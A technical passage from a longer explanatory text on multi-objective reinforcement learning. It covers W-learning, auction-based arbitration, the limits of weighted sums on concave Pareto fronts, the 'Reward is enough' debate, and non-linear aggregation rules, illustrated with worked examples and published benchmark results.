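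Surmeli and Gross give several reasons why the single learner did better. It saw all the inputs together and could use them as landmarks. It also learned from the total reward how much each task should count in each situation. Under W-learning, the agents' relative strengths were fixed for the whole maze, although different strengths worked better in different places. The single learner also took into account the reward lost in moving from one goal to the next, while W-learning plans for only one agent at a time.

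Their task was much smaller than Humphrys's, which may be why a single learner could master it. The two experiments together suggest that splitting a task helps mainly when the whole task is too large to learn at once.

### What remains wrong when the weights change

Both methods keep the self-centred assumption that caused attractors. In the two-goal task, each agent's scores already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling changes nothing. As with fixed weights, the robot moves only if one agent's weight is more than nine times the other's. The goals are equally near and valuable, so we would expect the decision values to be equal and the robot never to move.

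W-learning does get the robot moving, because staying is neither agent's first choice. It also avoids some of the dithering that sums can cause. Suppose the robot stands in a corridor between two equally valuable goals, and one agent's goal is n steps away. A step in the wrong direction costs that agent

γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ⁺¹

because it will reach its goal two steps later than if the robot had obeyed it. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.154 for a goal three steps away and 0.125 for one five steps away. The robot steps towards the nearer goal, after which the losses are 0.171 and 0.112. The nearer goal's lead has grown, so the robot keeps going. Several agents with distant goals can't pull it away by combining their losses, because W-learning compares agents one at a time.

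Neither method fixes the two-door example. Both agents still rank door A first, so W-learning chooses it, and no positive decision values can make door B's total higher than door A's.

The formula for W shows why, because its term maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b) is the value of the next state if the arbitrator obeys agent i from then on. Even if the arbitrator will overrule an agent ten times in a row, the agent calculates each loss as if the arbitrator will obey it afterwards. A weight that depends on the state can correct how much the agent's scores count now, but the scores will still include this false assumption.

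### From learned losses to auctions

W-learning originally stored its values in tables, which become too large when there are many states. Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic (2023), in *Deep W-Networks*, replaced the tables with neural networks. Each objective has one network for its Q-values and another for its W-values. On two standard problems, one with a submarine looking for treasure and one with an underpowered car climbing a hill, the design did better than a standard deep Q-network and found the best available trade-offs between the objectives. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies the design to a web server that must balance response time against the cost of changing its configuration. The program updates the W-networks only after a delay, so that the Q-values can settle first.

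Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, keep the idea that the most urgent objective takes control, but train the agents against each other. At regular intervals, every agent submits a bid along with its action, and the highest bidder controls the robot for the next few steps. The training penalizes bidding, because otherwise all the agents learn to bid too high. One version penalizes only the winner, and the other penalizes every bidder.

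An agent should base its bid on its "control gain", the difference between what it can expect if it wins the next few steps and what it can expect if it loses them. Both expectations include the later auctions, some of which the agent will lose, and this removes the self-centred assumption. In the two-door example, each agent would win the turn at the fork about half the time, so door A would be worth at most 0.45 to each. Door B is worth 0.7 to each, so both should now choose it. The correction comes from predicting what the whole system will do, as in joint-policy evaluation, rather than from the changing weights.

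Shabadi and Mallik tested the auctions in a simulated shelter, where a robot tries to feed eight wandering cats before they disappear, and in the Atari games *Assault* and *Air Raid*. The shelter score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. All scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Cat shelter | *Assault* | *Air Raid* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, every bidder pays | 72.52 | 576.64 | 3,870.45 |
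| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.44 | 556.05 | 3,902.55 |
| Best single learner | 51.78 | 358.60 | 3,549.33 |
| Deep W-Networks | −10.27 | 310.80 | 2,438.38 |

Deep W-Networks came last in all three. Shabadi and Mallik point out that this doesn't prove the design is at fault, and the systems also use different learning algorithms. The auctions' success doesn't always come from urgency. In *Assault*, most bids were 0, so control passed between the agents almost at random. The advantage there may have come mainly from giving each target its own agent.

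In the shelter, weights that changed with the situation helped even a single learner, with no separate agents. It scored 51.78 when the researchers weighted the rewards for the cats by urgency, about the same as the auction in which only the winner pays. In three other versions it scored between −51.59 and −14.15.

In another test, the robot also had to keep its battery charged, and the cats had different priorities. With the auction, the battery ran out an average of 0.07 times per episode, compared with 3.81 for a single learner trained on an unweighted sum of the rewards. But the researchers had raised the charging agent's effective bids by an amount that depended on the battery level, so they again had to decide how one objective's urgency compares with another's.

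An auction also doesn't account for how many agents would benefit from the same action. Shabadi and Mallik describe a robot that heads for one very hungry cat in a corner while all the others wait in the opposite corner, even when feeding the larger group would earn more. They plan to consider the urgency of whole groups, perhaps through majority voting, which would bring back some of the adding across agents that the auction replaced.

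## Which behaviours can no choice of fixed weights produce?

Even if every agent's scores are accurate, a fixed-weight sum can also fail in the opposite way, by never picking a compromise that people want.

The cleaning robot from earlier has three routes. Route A scores 10 for dirt and 0 for recharging, route B scores 0 and 10, and route C is a compromise. With weight w on dirt and 1 − w on recharging, A totals 10w and B totals 10(1 − w), so the higher total is always at least 5.

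| Scores for route C | Total for C | When C wins |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 6 | w between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | Never |

Even with scores of (4, 4), C isn't dominated, because A is worse for recharging and B is worse for dirt. An owner who wants a fairly clean floor and a fairly full battery might prefer C to both. A dominated action can't win with positive weights, but an action that isn't dominated may be unable to win too.

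### The Pareto front and the convex hull

If we plot each route as a point, with dirt score on the horizontal axis and recharging score on the vertical axis, the Pareto front is the set of points that no other point dominates. All three routes are on it, whichever scores C has.

Options with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. As this line moves up and to the right, the last point it touches has the highest total. That point is always on the boundary of the convex hull, which is the area inside an elastic band stretched around all the points. Between A and B, the boundary runs through (5, 5). A route at (6, 6) would push the boundary outwards, so some choice of weights would give it the highest total. A route at (4, 4) lies inside the boundary, in what researchers call a concave region of the Pareto front, so no choice of weights can give it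 the highest total.

Despite this limit, linear functions are "by far the most popular" way to combine objectives in Markov decision processes, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### When a coin toss fills the gap

Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between route A and route B. Over many runs it averages (5, 5), which is better than route C's (4, 4) on both objectives. Route C is therefore unnecessary if only the averages matter.

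This holds in general. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies can include random choices, the achievable averages form a convex shape, one without dents, and every Pareto-optimal policy is then optimal for some set of weights. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that deterministic policies, which involve no chance, can achieve every corner of this shape. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for long-run average costs, even a non-linear preference needs a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives, provided only that improving one objective without worsening another always counts as better.

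At equal weights, though, A, B and every mixture of them total 5, so the weights don't determine the proportions and an engineer has to choose them separately.

Mixing doesn't help if each run matters by itself. Suppose the owner judges results by whichever objective does worse.

| Behaviour | Average result | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower score in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route C every time | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
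| A or B by coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is better if the owner cares about the average over many runs, and route C is better if the owner cares about each run. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues illustrate the difference in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (2025). A commuter may accept an occasional slow journey if the average is good, but a patient who suffers severe side effects gains nothing from other patients' good results. They also point out that in some applications only deterministic policies may be acceptable.

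### A submarine and ten treasures

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have long known about this limit. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008), Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued that systems should produce a set of solutions instead of one, and introduced three test problems with known Pareto fronts.

The best-known test of this kind is Deep Sea Treasure, which also comes from Vamplew's group. A submarine searches for treasure and receives a penalty of 1 for every step. More distant treasures are worth more, so it has to balance treasure against time. In the concave version, the best routes to the ten treasures are all Pareto-optimal, but those in the middle lie inside the convex hull.

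Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained a Q-learner on this version with 11 pairs of weights, for 400,000 steps each. Averaged over ten trials, linear weights found two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. With their discount factor of 0.9, these are worth (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64) in treasure and time. From these values, we can work out that the nearest treasure wins whenever the weight on treasure is below about 0.30 and the farthest wins above that, so adding more weights between the 11 wouldn't have found any other solutions.

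One treasure in the middle is worth 6.78, with a time penalty of 7.46. A submarine that went to the farthest treasure about a third of the time, and otherwise to the nearest, would collect as much on average with a time penalty of only 3.5. The middle treasures therefore matter only to someone who cares about individual trips or can't accept a random choice.

Shah and Jeewa also tested the Chebyshev rule, which compares each option with an ideal point that has the best value for every objective. It picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the three-route example, the ideal is (10, 10). With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and B but 3 for C (4, 4), so the rule picks C. In Deep Sea Treasure, however, it found only three solutions, while Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated results for each action, found nine.

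A learner won't necessarily find a compromise that its rule can represent. In a larger task with three kinds of objects to collect, linear weights did better than the Chebyshev rule, finding more solutions and covering a larger range of outcomes (71.4 against 49.0 on the researchers' measure).

### Is a single reward enough?

The limits of weighted sums became part of a wider argument in *Reward is enough* (2021), where Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs to recognise nuts, handle them and remember where it hid them. They define reward as a single number per step, and say that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They prefer this general formulation to special methods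 for multiple objectives.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021; journal version July 2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that linear weights can't reach solutions in concave regions and that a single number can't represent some preferences. Their example is lexicographic order, in which any improvement in the first objective outweighs any change in the second. They also argued that a learner that sees only the combined reward can't adapt quickly when priorities change, and that separate rewards are more general, since a list of rewards can contain just one.

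The problem with concave regions applies to weighted sums, but not to every method that uses a single reward. In a January 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe how a designer could keep separate totals outside the learner, apply any non-linear rule to them at the end of a run, and give the learner the result as one reward. They think this would make learning harder.

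No single number can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities, but if a robot has a limited set of policies to choose from, a large enough weight has the same effect. For example, if different collision totals always differ by at least 1, and dirt totals never differ by more than 50, a collision weight above 50 always puts avoiding collisions first. But expected collisions can differ by tiny amounts, and then the weight has to be very large.

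The disagreement is therefore partly about *when* to turn several numbers into one. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that the user's benefit from a policy is a single number in the end, but argue that writing this number down before learning starts can be impossible, impractical or undesirable. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, took a stronger position. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall him saying in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

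Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that handling the objectives separately generally takes more computation, and that researchers have spent less time optimising the algorithms.

### Rules that can pick the compromise

A threshold is one way to reach a compromise such as C (4, 4). The owner might require a recharging score of at least 3 and then ask for as much dirt collection as possible. Route A fails the requirement, and C collects more dirt than B, so the rule selects C. This rule is called thresholded lexicographic ordering. A maximin rule, which maximises the lowest score, would also select C.

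Both rules are abrupt. Maximin ignores every objective except the worst one, and a threshold gives an objective no further importance once the robot has reached it. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, look for something in between. Their main proposal transforms each objective's value x before adding the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

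Each further gain counts for less and each further loss for more. Route A then totals ln 11, or 2.40, while C totals 2 × ln 5, or 3.22, so C wins. C would win whenever its two scores were equal and above about 2.32.

The rule depends heavily on units. A loss of 3 contributes −19.1, and offsetting it would take a gain of nearly 200 million on another objective. If the designer measured the same loss in units ten times larger, it would be 0.3 and contribute only −0.35.

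Smith and colleagues compared this rule with a thresholded method on four tasks. The rule learned faster on three and performed equally well after training. They note that learners with a threshold sometimes stop doing anything useful when the risk of crossing a safety limit is too high, and a smooth curve can avoid this.

### Why ordinary Q-learning loses its guarantee

With a weighted sum, the value of a run is the total of the weighted rewards at each step. Roijers and colleagues use this to show that, for any weights, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. They point out that this does not hold for non-linear rules in general.

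Suppose the owner judges a run by the lower of its two totals, and the robot has one choice left, between rewards of (0, 10) and (4, 4).

| Collected so far | Result after (0, 10) | Result after (4, 4) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Lower total 0 | Lower total 4 | (4, 4) |
| (10, 0) | Lower total 10 | Lower total 4 | (0, 10) |

The robot is in the same place with the same options, but the right choice depends on what it has already collected. Q-learning's guarantee holds only if the current state contains everything relevant, so it no longer applies.

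The designer can restore the missing information by adding the rewards so far to the state, but this makes the table of Q-values much larger. The alternative in the Alignment Forum post is to give no reward until the end of the run. A robot that moves through a whole house then gets only one reward and has to learn which of its many actions led to it.

### Averages that mislead the learner

Storing separate Q-values for each objective and applying a non-linear rule to them creates another problem. *Value Function Interference and Greedy Action Selection in Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2024) demonstrates this problem in a task with three objectives and no randomness. The user's benefit is twice the total reward for the first objective minus the product of the totals for the other two.

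| First choice | Second choice | Totals | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Either door 1 | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| Left | or door 2 | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| Right | Door 3 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| Right | Door 4 | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

(The names of the choices are invented.) The learner should go left. But doors 1 and 2 are equally good, and Q-learners usually break ties at random. The Q-values for going left therefore approach the average of the two results, (7, −3, −3), which has a benefit of only 5. Going right appears to be worth 7, so the learner goes right.

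If two results have equal weighted totals, their average has the same total, so a linear rule must give all three the same value. A curved rule can give the average a lower or higher value than either result.

The researchers ran 100 trials of 500 episodes at each of many settings. Always choosing the lower-numbered door in a tie reduced the number of trials that ended with the wrong policy by 1,493, or almost 30% of all trials, and always choosing the higher-numbered door reduced it by 1,385. At some settings, though, most or all trials still ended with the wrong policy. Tie-breaking doesn't help when the environment is random and each run matters. For these tasks, the researchers recommend learning the whole distribution of results instead of the average.

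### Space traders and noisy Q-values

Small errors in Q-values are also more dangerous under a threshold. Ding and colleagues give an example with two actions whose values are (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). An action's benefit is its second number, minus 100 if its first number is not above 8.8. The correct choice is the first action, with a benefit of 5. If the learner overestimates the second action's first number by 0.5, that action appears to pass the threshold and have a benefit of 6, but its real benefit is −94. With a single reward or a linear rule, an error just large enough to change the choice reduces the benefit by no more than the size of the error.

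They tested how much such errors matter in a task called Space Traders. A trader flies to another planet and back. For each leg, the trader can take a safe route, a faster route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The goal is the lowest average time among plans that succeed at least 88% of the time. The table shows five of the nine possible plans.

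| Way out | Way back | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 100% | 22.0 |
| Safe | Fast | 90% | 19.9 |
| Fast | Safe | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleporter | Safe | 85% | 8.5 |
| Teleporter | Teleporter | 72% | 0 |

The best single plan is to fly fast and return safely. Standard multi-objective Q-learning ended with this plan in only 1 of 20 runs, and in 13 runs it ended with the safe way out and the fast way back. Gradually lowering the learning rate reduced the noise, but then all 20 runs ended with that same wrong plan.

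The remaining error comes from deciding one planet at a time. On the second planet, the fast return succeeds 90% of the time, so it seems to pass the 88% threshold, but that figure leaves out the runs that failed on the way there. Once the learner has settled on a fast return, a fast outward flight would lower the overall chance of success to 81%, so the learner chooses the safe outward flight.

Ding and colleagues then tried several remedies and tested some of them on two variants of the task. One variant adds an extra stop, and the other swaps the flight times of the two legs. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best plan.

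| Method | Original task | Extra stop | Swapped times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for failure, falling learning rate | 20 | 0 | Not tested |
| Statistics from all runs, falling learning rate | 20 | Not tested | 0 |
| Whole plan chosen at the start, falling learning rate | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Whole plan chosen at the start, constant learning rate | 14 | 10 | 13 |

The last two rows separate the effect of noise from the effect of deciding one planet at a time. Choosing the whole plan in advance removes the second effect, so the drop from 59 successes out of 60 to 37 comes from noise. But this method has to compare every possible plan, and with three actions in each state there are nine plans for two states and 59,049 for ten.

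No fixed weights can produce the fast-then-safe plan either. Suppose a success is worth v units of time. The trader should teleport both ways if v is below about 67, teleport out and take the safe route back if v is between 67 and 90, and take the safe route both ways if v is above 90. However, mixing plans can do better than the fast-then-safe plan. If the trader teleports out on 80% of trips, takes the safe route out on the rest and always takes the safe route back, 88% of trips succeed and the average time is 11.2 instead of 14.5. Fixed linear weights can produce both of the plans in this mixture.

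### Objectives that discount the future differently

The calculations so far assume that all objectives have the same discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with different discount factors. Each day, someone can either play, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or work, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

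Two days are enough to show the conflict. Today, the person values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the best plan is to play today and work tomorrow. But the next day, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so the person plays again.

The gap becomes large over an unlimited number of days. Playing once and then always working is worth 3.20, and always working is worth 3.00. Someone who decides afresh every day keeps planning to work tomorrow but plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

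A single reward that depends only on the current state and action can't represent the best plan, because the state is the same every day and the learner can't tell whether it has already had its day of play. Pitis proves a general version of this. The combined preference should satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, stay consistent over time, and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. If the objectives' discount factors can differ, no combined preference meets all these conditions unless it depends on the past.

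The proposed fix changes the weights over time, multiplying each one by its objective's discount factor after every step. If both weights start at 1, the next day's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. The weighted value of work is then 0.27 and that of play is 0.25, so the person works as planned. The learner must store only one extra number per objective.

The first day's preferences then determine what happens on all later days, which may be undesirable if people's preferences change or a system serves several generations. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade.

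### When are linear weights enough?

If the owner's preferences are linear, a weighted sum leaves out nothing the owner wants. For example, if avoiding a collision is always worth as much to the owner as collecting five pieces of dirt, however many of either there have been, the owner has no reason to want a compromise that the sum can't reach.

Pitis's paper also gives an argument, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, that preferences *should* be linear in this sense. The theorem applies when each objective and the combined preference satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and when any two options that are equally good under every objective are also equally good under the combined preference. The combined value is then a weighted sum of the objectives' values. With equal discount factors, this justifies fixed weights.

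The argument counts against choosing route C (4, 4). Both agents value the coin toss between A and B at 5 and route C at 4, so both prefer the toss. But by the same axioms, an owner who prefers C to both A and B must also prefer C to the toss. The owner can reject the axioms, for instance because fairness in each run matters, or can say that the scores don't measure value correctly, since the tenth unit of battery charge may be worth less than the first.

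If the problem is in the scores, a designer can correct them and still add them. Smith and colleagues' rule does this by transforming each objective before adding. The simulated animal with four needs was similar, since its rewards were larger when a level was far from its target.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, raises an objection that applies to non-linear rules too. Some people prefer neither of two options but don't consider them equal. Suppose someone can't choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. If they considered the two equal, a small discount on the Lisbon trip would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. Any rule that gives each option a single score has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, so it can't represent this kind of choice.

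Recent experiments suggest that non-linear rules don't always deliver their theoretical advantage. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule handles concave fronts better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the front also has breaks. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how several non-linear rules failed when tested in a widely used training method, in one case because the estimates became too noisy.

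The front may also have no important gaps. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared linear weights with a method that works on fronts of any shape, using both to reduce bias in predictions from census data. The two fronts looked similar, although the linear method needed more sets of weights to cover its front. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses a Chebyshev rule to improve harnesses, the software that turns a language model into an agent. On one benchmark for secure code, early rounds produced two harnesses that didn't dominate each other. By the last round, a single harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have picked it.
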